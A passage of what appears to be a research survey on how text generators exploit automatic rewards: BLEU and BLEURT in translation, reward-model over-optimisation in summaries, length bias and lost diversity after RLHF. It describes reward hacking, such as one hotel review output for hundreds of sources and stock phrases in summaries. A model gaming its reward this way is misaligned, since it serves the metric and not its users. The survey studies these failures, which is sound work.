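This experiment uses a random reward in place of a constant one, because a constant would have no effect in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward. The control was worth running because other researchers had found that random rewards improved Qwen models at mathematics. Here, the random reward raised the larger Qwen model's score by one point and lowered the smaller one's by more than four. The larger model's 10.3-point gain with BLEU therefore came from the content of the reward and not just from more training on the model's own answers.

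The comparison with supervised training is less favourable to BLEU than it looks. One supervised pass took about 156 updates, while GRPO took 1,250. When Chang and colleagues gave supervised training the same number of updates, it beat the BLEU reward on both Qwen models and nearly matched it on Llama. They point out that no comparison between the two methods is strictly fair, but the experiment gives little reason to think that a BLEU reward gets more out of a set of references than repeated supervised training does. It does show that BLEU can be a harmless and useful reward in conditions that the older studies did not test.

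The factual claims in the trained answers were also better supported. On long questions about history, the answers scored 54.2 on a measure that checks claims against web searches, compared with 50.5 for the reward-model version and 51.4 after one supervised pass. The measure doesn't check whether a claim answers the question.

### How prompts and references change the result

In smaller runs with 1,000 prompts, Chang and colleagues varied the prompts while keeping the reward fixed. Training the larger Qwen model on the hardest prompts gave an average of 45.3, random prompts gave 40.7, and prompts of medium difficulty gave 38.8. The easiest prompts gave 33.4, slightly below the starting model. On an easy prompt, all eight samples may already resemble the reference, so GRPO can learn only from incidental differences in wording. On a hard prompt, the starting model may not answer at all. In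 one example, it responded to a request for headlines with Python code and Korean text. Almost any metric would score a real answer higher than that, so some of BLEU's success may come from teaching a pretrained model to behave like an assistant.

They also kept the 1,000 hardest prompts and changed the references:

| Source of the references | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original dataset | 45.3 |
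| Five sources together | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

Gemini was one of the strongest models on the list, yet using its references eliminated the gain, probably because of their length. They averaged 670 tokens over the full set of prompts, but the policy could write at most 512 during training, so BLEU's brevity penalty would favour longer samples regardless of their content. References that agreed better with human preferences tended to produce better models, but the correlation was only 0.34, and five sources are too few to establish a trend.

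Five references did no better than the original ones. This is a little surprising, because several references should reduce the pull towards a compromise answer. But the original references were partly human and may have been better, so the two sets may differ in quality as well as number.

With five references, BERTScore and BLEU both reached 44.2 as rewards. Li, Chang and colleagues also used GRPO but had no such success with BERTScore or ROUGE-L when their references included casual forum answers. The contrast is consistent with the view that reference quality matters a great deal. However, only the runs by Chang and colleagues change the references alone, and the Gemini result may have more to do with length than quality.

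### Stock openings and creative answers

After BLEU training, the larger Qwen model began 27.1 per cent of its answers with "Certainly!" and the smaller one 51.6 per cent. The word appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of the references, so using it would rarely have raised the BLEU score directly. After training with the reward model, the larger model began 35.2 per cent of its answers with "Sure!" and the smaller one 70.6 per cent. Such openings were rare in the untrained Qwen models and in every version of Llama.

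Chang and colleagues conclude that GRPO amplified a slight tendency from Qwen's pretraining. The behaviour appeared with two different rewards but not with a different model, which supports their conclusion. BLEU also does little to discourage it, because one unmatched word in a 300-word answer lowers unigram precision by about 0.3 per cent.

The reward may still have contributed indirectly. Training gives every word in a sample the same credit, so if samples that open with "Certainly!" are more likely to continue with a proper answer, the opening gains probability along with the answer, even though the metric doesn't reward the opening itself. Measuring how often these openings appear after training on the random reward would help distinguish this effect from drift that needs no reward.

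The paper reports scores on the creative tasks of WildBench, one of its four benchmarks. The larger Qwen model scored 51.3 before training, 60.4 after one supervised pass, 66.7 after BLEU training and 67.2 after training with the reward model. BLEU training scored lower than the reward model on the smaller Qwen model (58.4 to 61.5) and higher on Llama (66.4 to 63.3). These figures suggest that training against a single reference doesn't spoil an individual story or poem. The appendices measure repetition within an answer, but the paper doesn't measure variety among several answers to the same prompt. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because the theory predicts a loss of that variety.

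For both Qwen models, repetition within an answer after BLEU training fell between the levels for the two alternatives. In the larger model's answers, 15.5 per cent of n-grams were repeats after BLEU training, compared with 13.2 per cent after training with the reward model and 20.1 per cent after one supervised pass. The answers averaged 686, 554 and 947 tokens respectively, and longer texts naturally repeat more. For Llama, however, BLEU training produced the shortest answers of the three methods, at 578 tokens, but the most repetition, at 18.9 per cent.

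### Human ratings of the BLEU-trained model

Two people compared answers to 120 prompts from versions of the larger Qwen model trained with BLEU and with a reward model, without knowing which was which. One rated the BLEU answer better or tied in 67.5 per cent of cases and the other in 52.5 per cent, so the second person preferred the reward-model answer in the remaining 47.5 per cent. In the 63 cases where both had a preference, they agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.34.

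Both raters were co-authors of the paper, but they had not set up the test or seen any outputs beforehand. Chang and colleagues also removed the openings "Certainly!" and "Sure!" before the comparison. These openings would have revealed which model wrote an answer, but removing them also hid the clearest stylistic side effect of the training. The result is compatible with equal quality and with a modest advantage for either model.

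The training was also short. One pass over 5,000 prompts gives a policy little time to learn to exploit a weakness in BLEU, and the larger Qwen model still scored below the 51.2 of Qwen's official chat version. Paulus and colleagues trained on ROUGE until the summaries were visibly broken. A much longer run with BLEU would test more fairly whether a strong model avoids that outcome or just hadn't trained long enough to reach it.

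### What the comparisons leave mixed together

Studies by Kiegeland and Kreutzer and by Chang and colleagues both show that an informative overlap reward has an effect that an empty reward doesn't. They measured that effect mainly with BLEU and with a language model as judge, so the evidence that the reward steers the model is stronger than the evidence that readers benefit. The optimiser itself affects translation scores, as the results with and without a baseline show, and probably also affects variety, since even an empty reward can sharpen the distribution. Wang and Chan found that captions for the same photograph became nearly identical after CIDEr training, but without an empty-reward run one can't tell how much of that came from CIDEr.

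It is harder to explain why BLEU worked for a chat model in 2025 when ROUGE had ruined summaries in 2017. The newer model was far larger and had been pretrained on much more text. Its training also used GRPO, hard prompts and mostly longer references, and stopped early. Chang and colleagues varied the prompts and references separately, and either choice could remove the whole gain. Their comparison of models was less controlled. The smaller Qwen model gained 3.7 points from BLEU and the larger one 10.3, but the smaller one also gained less from the reward model, so size seems to affect how much a model learns from any reward. Llama needed supervised training on all 50,000 prompts before reinforcement learning, which makes it a different kind of starting point.

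The role of the KL penalty in the BLEU result is also unclear, because the paper gives no penalty weight. The film-review experiment shows what a penalty can do, but it used a sentiment reward and a model about sixty times smaller. A direct test would train the same strong model on BLEU with and without the penalty, continue well past one pass, and compare several answers to each prompt.

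## What happens when learned scorers are optimised

Many of the failures so far occur because a formula leaves something out. SPICE, for example, has no term for repeated facts, and cosine similarity has none for length. A scorer trained on human judgements could in principle penalise anything people object to. The two main kinds are learned metrics and reward models. A learned metric, such as BLEURT, compares the output with a reference, and some also take the source text as input. A reward model scores an output given only the prompt.

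The argument about average similarity also applies to learned metrics that compare a text with a reference, so a compromise between possible references can score highest. A reward model uses no reference, so a good answer doesn't score lower for being unusual. In both cases, without a penalty, the best policy writes a single text for each prompt.

Learned scorers also bring a new risk, because each is a neural network trained on a limited sample of texts, and nobody knows in advance which unusual texts it will overrate. Training a text generator with one can still go well, as it did with PrefBERT and with the reward model that Chang and colleagues compared with BLEU.

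### A hotel review for a third of the test set

Yan and colleagues, whose results with BLEU and BERTScore came up earlier, also trained their translation models on learned metrics. Besides BLEURT these were COMET and UniTE, which learned from human ratings of translations. COMET reads the source sentence as well as the reference, and UniTE can work with or without the source. Each run began from the same likelihood-trained model for its language direction. On English–German, the scores had changed as follows by the time the training metric reached its peak:

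| Training metric | Its own score | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET | Updates to peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% | 100 |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | −3.0% | +13.4% | 550 |
| UniTE, without source | +19.1% | −31.7% | −11.5% | +2.7% | 400 |
| UniTE, with source | +21.7% | −39.1% | −15.3% | −4.3% | 600 |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −107% | −435% | 5,750 |
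| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −177% | −574% | 1,950 |

(A fall of more than 100 per cent means that the score became negative.)

The BLEURT-trained model translated 689 of the 3,003 test sentences with the same German hotel review, regardless of the English source. The review praises the location and the friendly staff, and includes the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "help-helpful". For another 386 sentences, the model produced a version that differs only in one capital letter, so the two together covered more than a third of the test set.

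BLEURT scores lie mostly between 0 and 1. The hotel review scored 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." BLEURT rates the review highly whatever the reference is, so the review can win for every prompt, unlike a consensus reply, which wins by being fairly close to all the likely references for one prompt.

Yan and colleagues measured the resulting sameness by the entropy of the outputs. The reference translations had an entropy of 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 sentences, so no two were alike. The BLEURT-trained model's outputs had an entropy of 6.58 bits, about the same as choosing at random among 96 sentences.

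Training on BLEURT also ruined English–Chinese translation, but in the three directions into English, the other metrics held steady or rose. This may be because BLEURT was trained on more or better English data, although the experiments did not test this.

BARTScore is a borderline case of a learned scorer because it uses a language model's probabilities but was not trained on human ratings. Training on BARTScore produced the "Mallorca!" loops in German–English translation. For English–German, BARTScore was the probability of the translation given the source, with no reference, and the translations also collapsed.

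### Causes and remedies

Yan and colleagues give two causes for these collapses, the first of which is the data. The English–German training corpus contains many similar hotel reviews, so the translation model could already produce such sentences easily. They suggest that BLEURT tolerates the reviews because its own training data also came from translation corpora. The model's familiarity with hotel reviews helps explain how training reached the exploit. Minimum risk training can reward only the candidates it samples, and a beam search with 12 outputs is unlikely to produce a hotel review for a political speech. But it would produce one for a sentence about a hotel, and updates on such sentences could make the review more likely for other inputs.

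The second cause is the metric's design. BARTScore gives high scores to text that a language model can easily predict, and after several copies of "Mallorca!", another copy is very easy to predict.

Both remedies bring back information about individual words. One adds the cross-entropy loss to the objective, as Paulus and colleagues did with ROUGE. It worked best with a weight of 0.6 or 0.4 on the BLEURT term and the rest on the cross-entropy loss. At those weights, BLEU and BERTScore stayed level while the learned metrics rose. The other trains on two metrics together, since a text that exploits one metric's weakness usually scores badly on the other. BLEURT with BERTScore and BLEURT with COMET both restored the entropy to 11.55 bits, and the second pair raised COMET and UniTE by about 14.5 per cent.

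These gains are less certain than the collapse. The collapse is obvious from the output, where a hotel review appears as the translation of a political speech, but Yan and colleagues judged the improvements by other metrics. COMET and UniTE build on the same pretrained encoder, so a rise in one only weakly confirms a rise in the other. Yan and colleagues concede that their method can't reveal a defect that all the metrics share.

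The same doubt applies to the runs that optimised COMET or UniTE alone, which lowered BLEU by 15 to 39 per cent. Yan and colleagues suggest that the translations became closer to the references in meaning but used different words. This is plausible for COMET, because BERTScore fell by only 3 per cent, but less convincing for UniTE with the source, because BERTScore fell by 15 per cent and the COMET score also fell.

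The runs that optimised BLEU and BERTScore did not collapse, but they are a weak test because the starting model already had a high BLEU. BLEU peaked within 200 updates in every language direction, and it never rose for English–German or English–Chinese.

### Wrong numbers and names

A scorer can also miss differences smaller than a change of subject. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, looked for such weaknesses in COMET without training a translator on it. They sampled 100 translations of each of about 2,000 German and English news sentences and, for each sentence, kept the translation with the highest average COMET score against the others.

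The selected translations often had the wrong number or name even when most of the 100 samples had the right one. In one, a musician leaves his band in 1980, although the source says 1970. In another, the Algerian president Tebboune becomes "Tebboene". After checking the mismatches by hand, Amrhein and Sennrich found that 4.4 per cent of numbers were wrong when they selected with BLEU, 7.2 per cent with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6 per cent with the 2021 version. The 2021 version did worse than the 2020 one even though it had been trained on more detailed annotations of translation errors.

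To measure the blindness directly, they changed one thing at a time in a correct translation and recorded how far its average COMET score fell:

| Change | German–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| One digit of a number replaced | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| One letter of a name replaced | 0.056 | 0.064 |
| One letter of an ordinary noun replaced | 0.270 | 0.180 |
| A whole number replaced | 0.064 | 0.040 |
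| A whole noun replaced | 0.320 | 0.347 |

A spelling mistake in a noun lowered the score at least eleven times as much as a wrong digit did, although readers are less likely to notice the wrong digit and more likely to be misled by it. The scores of two correct human translations of the same sentence typically differed by 0.111, so a slightly better choice of words could easily outweigh a wrong date. The penalties were larger when Amrhein and Sennrich used human references instead of samples, but errors in nouns still lowered the score far more than errors in numbers.

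An earlier test had suggested that COMET could handle numbers, because it usually scored a correct human translation above the same translation with its numbers swapped. The two candidates were otherwise identical, so even a tiny penalty ranked them correctly. An optimiser chooses among candidates that differ in many ways at once, so the size of each penalty also matters.

Training COMET on more mistakes only partly solves the problem. Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 translations with corrupted numbers and names to some 640,000 original examples, lowered the ratings of the corrupted translations, and retrained the metric. With the largest reduction in ratings, the translations selected using COMET had more correct numbers, but still fewer than those selected using BLEU in both translation directions. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the underlying encoder represents different numbers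 almost identically, and that a little extra training doesn't undo this. Moratelli and colleagues similarly found that training CLIP on artificial caption mistakes helped less than training it on real failures.

This blind spot does not make COMET or BLEURT worse than BLEU overall. Amrhein and Sennrich cite a study in which people preferred translations selected with BLEURT to those from beam search. The blind spot concerns one kind of error, so how often it matters depends on how common that error is among the candidates. A model trained on COMET could make more of these errors over time, because the reward barely penalises them. Yan and colleagues did not count wrong numbers in their COMET run, so it is unknown whether this happened.

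### ROUGE against a reward model

Reward models dispense with the reference. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected about 65,000 human comparisons between two summaries of the same Reddit post. They trained a model to give the preferred summary $y^+$ a higher score than the other, $y^-$, by minimising

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

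where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability that people prefer the first summary.

They then compared this reward with ROUGE by best-of-$n$ selection. A supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote $n$ summaries of each post, with $n$ up to 2,048, and the researchers kept the one with the highest ROUGE score or the highest reward. As $n$ grew, the quality of the summaries chosen by ROUGE peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than the quality of those chosen by the reward model, and then fell much faster.

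Best-of-n doesn't update the policy, so the optimiser can't explain the difference between ROUGE and the reward model. The broken endings that Paulus and colleagues saw are unlikely to explain it either, since every candidate came from an ordinary supervised model. ROUGE was worse at choosing among readable summaries, even though it was calculated against the reference and the reward model's score was not.

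Scoring summaries by their overlap with a reference also limits what ROUGE can achieve. The paper mainly measures how often people prefer a summary to the human reference, and an exact copy of the reference could only tie. A reward model can give a better summary a higher score than the reference. After the 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on a reward model with reinforcement learning, people preferred its summaries to the references 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a supervised model about ten times its size.

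Stiennon and colleagues also checked how often each scorer agreed with a human labeller about which of two summaries was better. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model:

| Source of the summaries | ROUGE | Reward model (6.7B) | Another labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1.3B | 57.7% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| Supervised, 6.7B | 56.9% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| Trained on a reward model, 6.7B | 49.9% | 62.3% | 60.4% |

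ROUGE did no better than chance at ranking summaries from the best model. Agreement between labellers also fell, so part of ROUGE's drop came from the summaries being closer in quality and harder to rank. The reward model lost about as many points as ROUGE but started higher.

### Summaries past the peak

The reward model could also become unreliable when optimised too strongly. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies on an early version of it, with progressively weaker KL penalties, and had people compare the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, the reward kept rising while people liked the summaries less, and eventually higher rewards corresponded to worse summaries.

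"Learning to summarize from human feedback" includes eight summaries from an over-optimised policy. In the reference summary for one post, a 28-year-old man in San Jose would like to learn gymnastics. The policy's version begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends in a plea for help. All eight summaries contain three question marks in a row, "negatively effecting" and "dumbass", whether the post is about a broken fridge, a flatmate's rent or old scars.

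These summaries are ungrammatical and resemble one another across posts. Stiennon and colleagues point out that, unlike the hotel review, they keep the gist of the post, so a reader could still match most of them to their posts. The reward model evidently still required the right topic but overrated an exasperated tone. Many of the Reddit posts ask for advice about a conflict, so a summary that mentions the conflict and asks for help may often have been the better of the two being compared. This is a guess, but it fits a test in which the researchers added "What should I do?" to reference summaries from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the added question higher 66 per cent of the time.

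Similar tests show which of the earlier weaknesses a reward model avoids. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, as in "the gunman kill police", the larger reward model scored the original higher in 97 per cent of cases. It scored the first three sentences of a post above the same sentences shuffled in 76 per cent of cases, whereas ROUGE is largely insensitive to such shuffling. The larger model did worse than the smaller one on repetition, scoring a post's title above the same title written twice only 58 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the smaller model.

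### The shape of the curve

Human judgements are too expensive for tracing over-optimisation in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores defined what counted as good. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

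They plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, this distance follows from $n$ alone. Let $u$ be the share of the starting model's outputs that score below a given output. One random output has a uniform $u$, while the best of $n$ has the density $n u^{n-1}$, so

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

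Even choosing the best of 2,048 samples gives a KL divergence of only 6.6 from the starting model, or a distance $d$ of about 2.6. The policy that wrote the gymnastics summary had a KL divergence of about 250, or a distance of about 16.

Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fitted the gold score $R$ well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

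The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ gives the early rate of improvement and $\beta$ gives how quickly that improvement diminishes. The researchers chose the first formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still held when they tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the gold score for best-of-n peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at $e \approx 2.7$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. The two methods look much more alike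 when measured against the proxy score.

A larger reward model moves the peak to a greater distance. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every proxy, while $\beta$ fell smoothly with size. Because $\beta$ is in the exponent, a small change in it moves the peak a lot. For example, if $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ falls from 0.30 to 0.25, the peak moves from a distance of 10.3 to 20.1 and its height rises from 3.1 to 5.0. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were barely better than chance.

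Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher level and so gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. It only made training converge sooner, which Gao and colleagues compare to stopping the run early, though they warn that other settings might give a different result. This is compatible with the film-review experiment of Ramamurthy and colleagues, where removing the penalty made the text less natural. The penalty may have helped there by keeping the policy close to the starting model rather than by leading it to better text.

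Gao and colleagues give two reasons why the gold score lags behind the proxy. The first is noise in the proxy. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, and both are normally distributed, the gold score rises on average by half as much as the proxy. Such noise slows progress but never reverses it. The second reason is that optimisation produces texts unlike any in the proxy's training data, where what the proxy learned may no longer hold. They think this accounts for most of the decline. The same difference between existing texts and optimised ones made SPICE look safe.

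Collecting new comparisons during training should therefore help. If a run covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, each with a new reward model trained on the latest outputs, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

so the extra gain is $\beta d \log k$. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

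The study's main weakness is that its gold scorer is itself a reward model, so it and the proxies may share errors that people would notice. The real decline could then begin earlier than the curves suggest. The curves also show only scores, so we can't tell from them whether the outputs became repetitive, bland or ungrammatical.

### Other methods and more data

Some methods learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation, which Zhao and colleagues used with BERTScore. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that such methods over-optimise much as reinforcement learning does. With GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the square root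 of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as that formula, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

A more recent study asks how far a given amount of preference data can take a policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat each possible response as a random draw from a normal distribution of quality with standard deviation $\sigma$. Two limits apply. A policy that moves a KL divergence of $K$ from its starting model can raise average quality by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The data set the other limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and reveal nothing about the rest, so the best possible policy picks the best of those that suit the prompt. If a share $p$ of responses suits a typical prompt, the gain $\Delta$ satisfies

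$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the second limit only slowly. With $p = 0.01$, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises it from $3.3\sigma$ to $3.9\sigma$, a gain of 20 per cent. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold scorer of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the gain, both for best-of-n and for a policy that reweights the starting model's outputs. The theory leaves out a real reward model's ability to generalise from one response to a similar one. The gold scorer is again a model, so the study has the same limitation as that of Gao and colleagues.

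### Longer answers

The most familiar side effect of training on reward models is longer output. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO on three sets of preferences: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and synthetic preferences between conversational replies (RLCD). They grouped the outputs by length and measured how much the reward had risen within each group.

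| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Preferred to the starting model, reward-model training | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Preferred to the starting model, length reward only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The last row comes from runs that rewarded only closeness to a target length. This reward did about as well as the reward models. The judges were simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, which may favour long answers, but that bias can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the length-reward model's answers averaged only 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave 141 tokens and a preference rate of 48 per cent. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the model from padding its answers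 with junk and so led it to write more descriptive ones. Without the penalty, the length-reward model's preference rate on WebGPT fell to 53 per cent.

The reward models learned a preference for longer answers from their training data and made it stronger. The longer answer was preferred in only 56 to 63 per cent of training pairs, yet the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt was 0.55 to 0.72. Singhal and colleagues found that the models' predictions were uncertain for most pairs. Where the predictions were more certain, the longer answer usually got the higher score, even when people had preferred the shorter one. Length seems to have been an easy pattern to learn from data that were otherwise hard to fit.

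Changes to PPO, such as a stronger KL penalty or a length penalty, made outputs shorter than in the standard run but still longer than before training. Balancing the preference data by length worked better on Stack, where it reduced the average to 148 tokens and the judges preferred the result to standard training 57 per cent of the time. On RLCD, however, the correlation with length barely changed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* also finds that correcting for length does not fix over-optimisation and might make it worse.

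A longer answer may be better because it says more. Stiennon and colleagues used human labellers and limited summaries to 48 tokens. They estimate that length explains about a third of their larger model's advantage over supervised training. With length held equal, people still preferred its summaries to the references about 65 per cent of the time. Optimising a good reward model can therefore improve summaries in ways other than length, at least when careful labellers supply the comparisons.

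### Which failures carry over

| Failure | Cause under similarity rewards | Counterpart under learned scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Bland output | The score averages over many possible references | No clear case in these experiments. Over-optimised summaries kept the gist of each post (Stiennon and colleagues) |
| Repetition | Recall, SPICE and whole-text cosines don't penalise repeats | Yes for BARTScore, with "Mallorca!" loops (Yan and colleagues). A reward model only weakly penalised a repeated title, but no policy looped |
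| Ungrammatical text | Loose words can match the reference, and some encoders ignore grammar | Yes, in over-optimised summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) and, more mildly, in the hotel review |
| Sameness across prompts | A policy that can't tell which reference applies falls back on one safe text | Yes, and more extreme: one hotel review for hundreds of sources (Yan and colleagues), stock phrases in every summary shown (Stiennon and colleagues) |
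| Wrong numbers and names | A wrong name costs no more than a wrong "the", and similar names have similar embeddings | Yes for COMET, in selection without training (Amrhein and Sennrich) |
| Padding | Extra words raise recall, or an F-score if they have a fair chance of matching | Yes, but for another reason: reward models learned that longer answers tend to win (Singhal and colleagues) |
| Good answers scored low for differing from the reference | The score depends only on closeness to the reference | Not for reward models, which use no reference. Possible for learned metrics, but not measured here |
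| Reward rises while quality falls | The score gives high marks to some bad text | Yes, according to human labellers (Stiennon and colleagues) and to a gold scorer (Gao and colleagues) |

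## Sameness in models trained on human preferences

The identical hotel reviews and the summaries full of stock phrases came from training that had gone badly wrong. Most preference training stops well before that point, and readers will often find nothing wrong with a single answer from the resulting model. They have to compare several answers to notice a loss of variety.

### Variety before and after reinforcement learning

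Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared the stages of the usual training recipe. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which here means training against a reward model.) They first trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA language model to predict the next word in summaries of about 120,000 Reddit posts, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. They then trained a reward model on the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, and used it both for PPO with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.05$ and for best-of-16 selection.

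For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They measured variety by counting distinct n-grams, with a correction for length, and by the average cosine between sentence embeddings. They also used a classifier to count how often sentences from two summaries contradicted or implied each other. They applied each measure to the 16 summaries of one post, and separately to a set with one summary from each post.

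After reinforcement learning, summaries of the same post were much more alike in both n-grams and embeddings. Summaries of different posts also became more alike, but by much less. The contradiction measure showed no clear difference in either case. Most of the lost variety was therefore among answers to the same prompt, which matters little to someone who wants one good summary.

Best-of-16 selection kept about as much variety across posts as supervised fine-tuning, or more, on the n-gram and embedding measures. GPT-4, as judge, also rated the best-of-16 summaries above those from reinforcement learning, so better summaries did not require more sameness across posts. But best-of-16 has a KL divergence of only $\log 16 - 15/16 \approx 1.8$ from the supervised model, and reinforcement learning usually moves much further, so the optimiser may matter less here than the distance from that model.

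A stronger KL penalty lowered quality, as expected, but it also lowered the variety of summaries for a single post. According to the formula for the best policy, a stronger penalty should increase variety, because the supervised model was the more varied of the two. The result doesn't refute the formula, because a training run may not reach the best policy, but it means that a developer can't count on a stronger penalty to restore variety.

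Kirk and colleagues found similar trends with a second family of models in five sizes. But in early tests on general instructions, they saw no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspect their measures work poorly on long answers.

### A preference for familiar text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces the loss of variety to human raters. Psychologists have long found that people prefer things that are familiar or easy to process. If raters choose between two equally good answers partly by familiarity, a reward model trained on their choices will learn the same bias.

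To measure familiarity, they used the probability that a base model, one trained only to predict text, assigns to an answer. They wrote the reward as

$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha \log p_0(y \mid x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. (Their version also has a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and so has no effect.) Under a KL penalty, the best policy then gives two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt probabilities in the ratio

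$$\frac{p^*(y_1)}{p^*(y_2)} = \left(\frac{p_0(y_1)}{p_0(y_2)}\right)^{\gamma} e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the first answer's real quality minus the second's, and the exponent $\gamma$ equals $1 + \alpha/\beta$. If the two answers are equally good, $\Delta$ is zero and the bias raises the original ratio of their probabilities to the power $\gamma$. Suppose a model gives three equally good jokes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With $\gamma = 3$, these become 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, so the first joke gains only because it was more likely at the start.

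To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. The answer with the higher per-token probability under the base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for another. In four more preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one in roughly 54 to 62 per cent of pairs. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of these datasets, so that result isn't evidence about human preferences.

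This is good evidence of a correlation, but equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clearly written answer is probably both more helpful and easier for a language model to predict, and some of $\alpha$ may reflect that.

The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but the estimates of $\alpha$ use the average per token. For answers of 100 tokens, a per-token $\alpha$ of 0.57 corresponds to 0.0057 for the whole answer. With $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent $\gamma$ is then about 1.1, whereas using 0.57 directly would give 12.4. With $\beta = 0.001$, an $\alpha$ of 0.0057 would give 6.7, so a weakly penalised policy could still lose much of its variety.

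### Asking for several answers

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which needs no training. The user asks the model for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. The researchers argue that a model with little variety returns its most likely response to any prompt. That response is the stock joke when the user requests one joke, but a varied set when the user requests several with their probabilities.

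One of their examples is a request for a story that begins "Without a goodbye". In all three stories from the direct prompt, a woman called Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold. With verbalized sampling, one story is about an email from a friend who is moving to Patagonia, another about the last star going out, and a third about a DJ who collapses at a club. The Elara stories are nearly the same, though they have plenty of detail, including a lipstick stain and a bookmark between pages 107 and 108, and are not bland in the way that the reply "I don't know" is.

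Raters compared pairs of outputs from each method and scored them from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | Five per request | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
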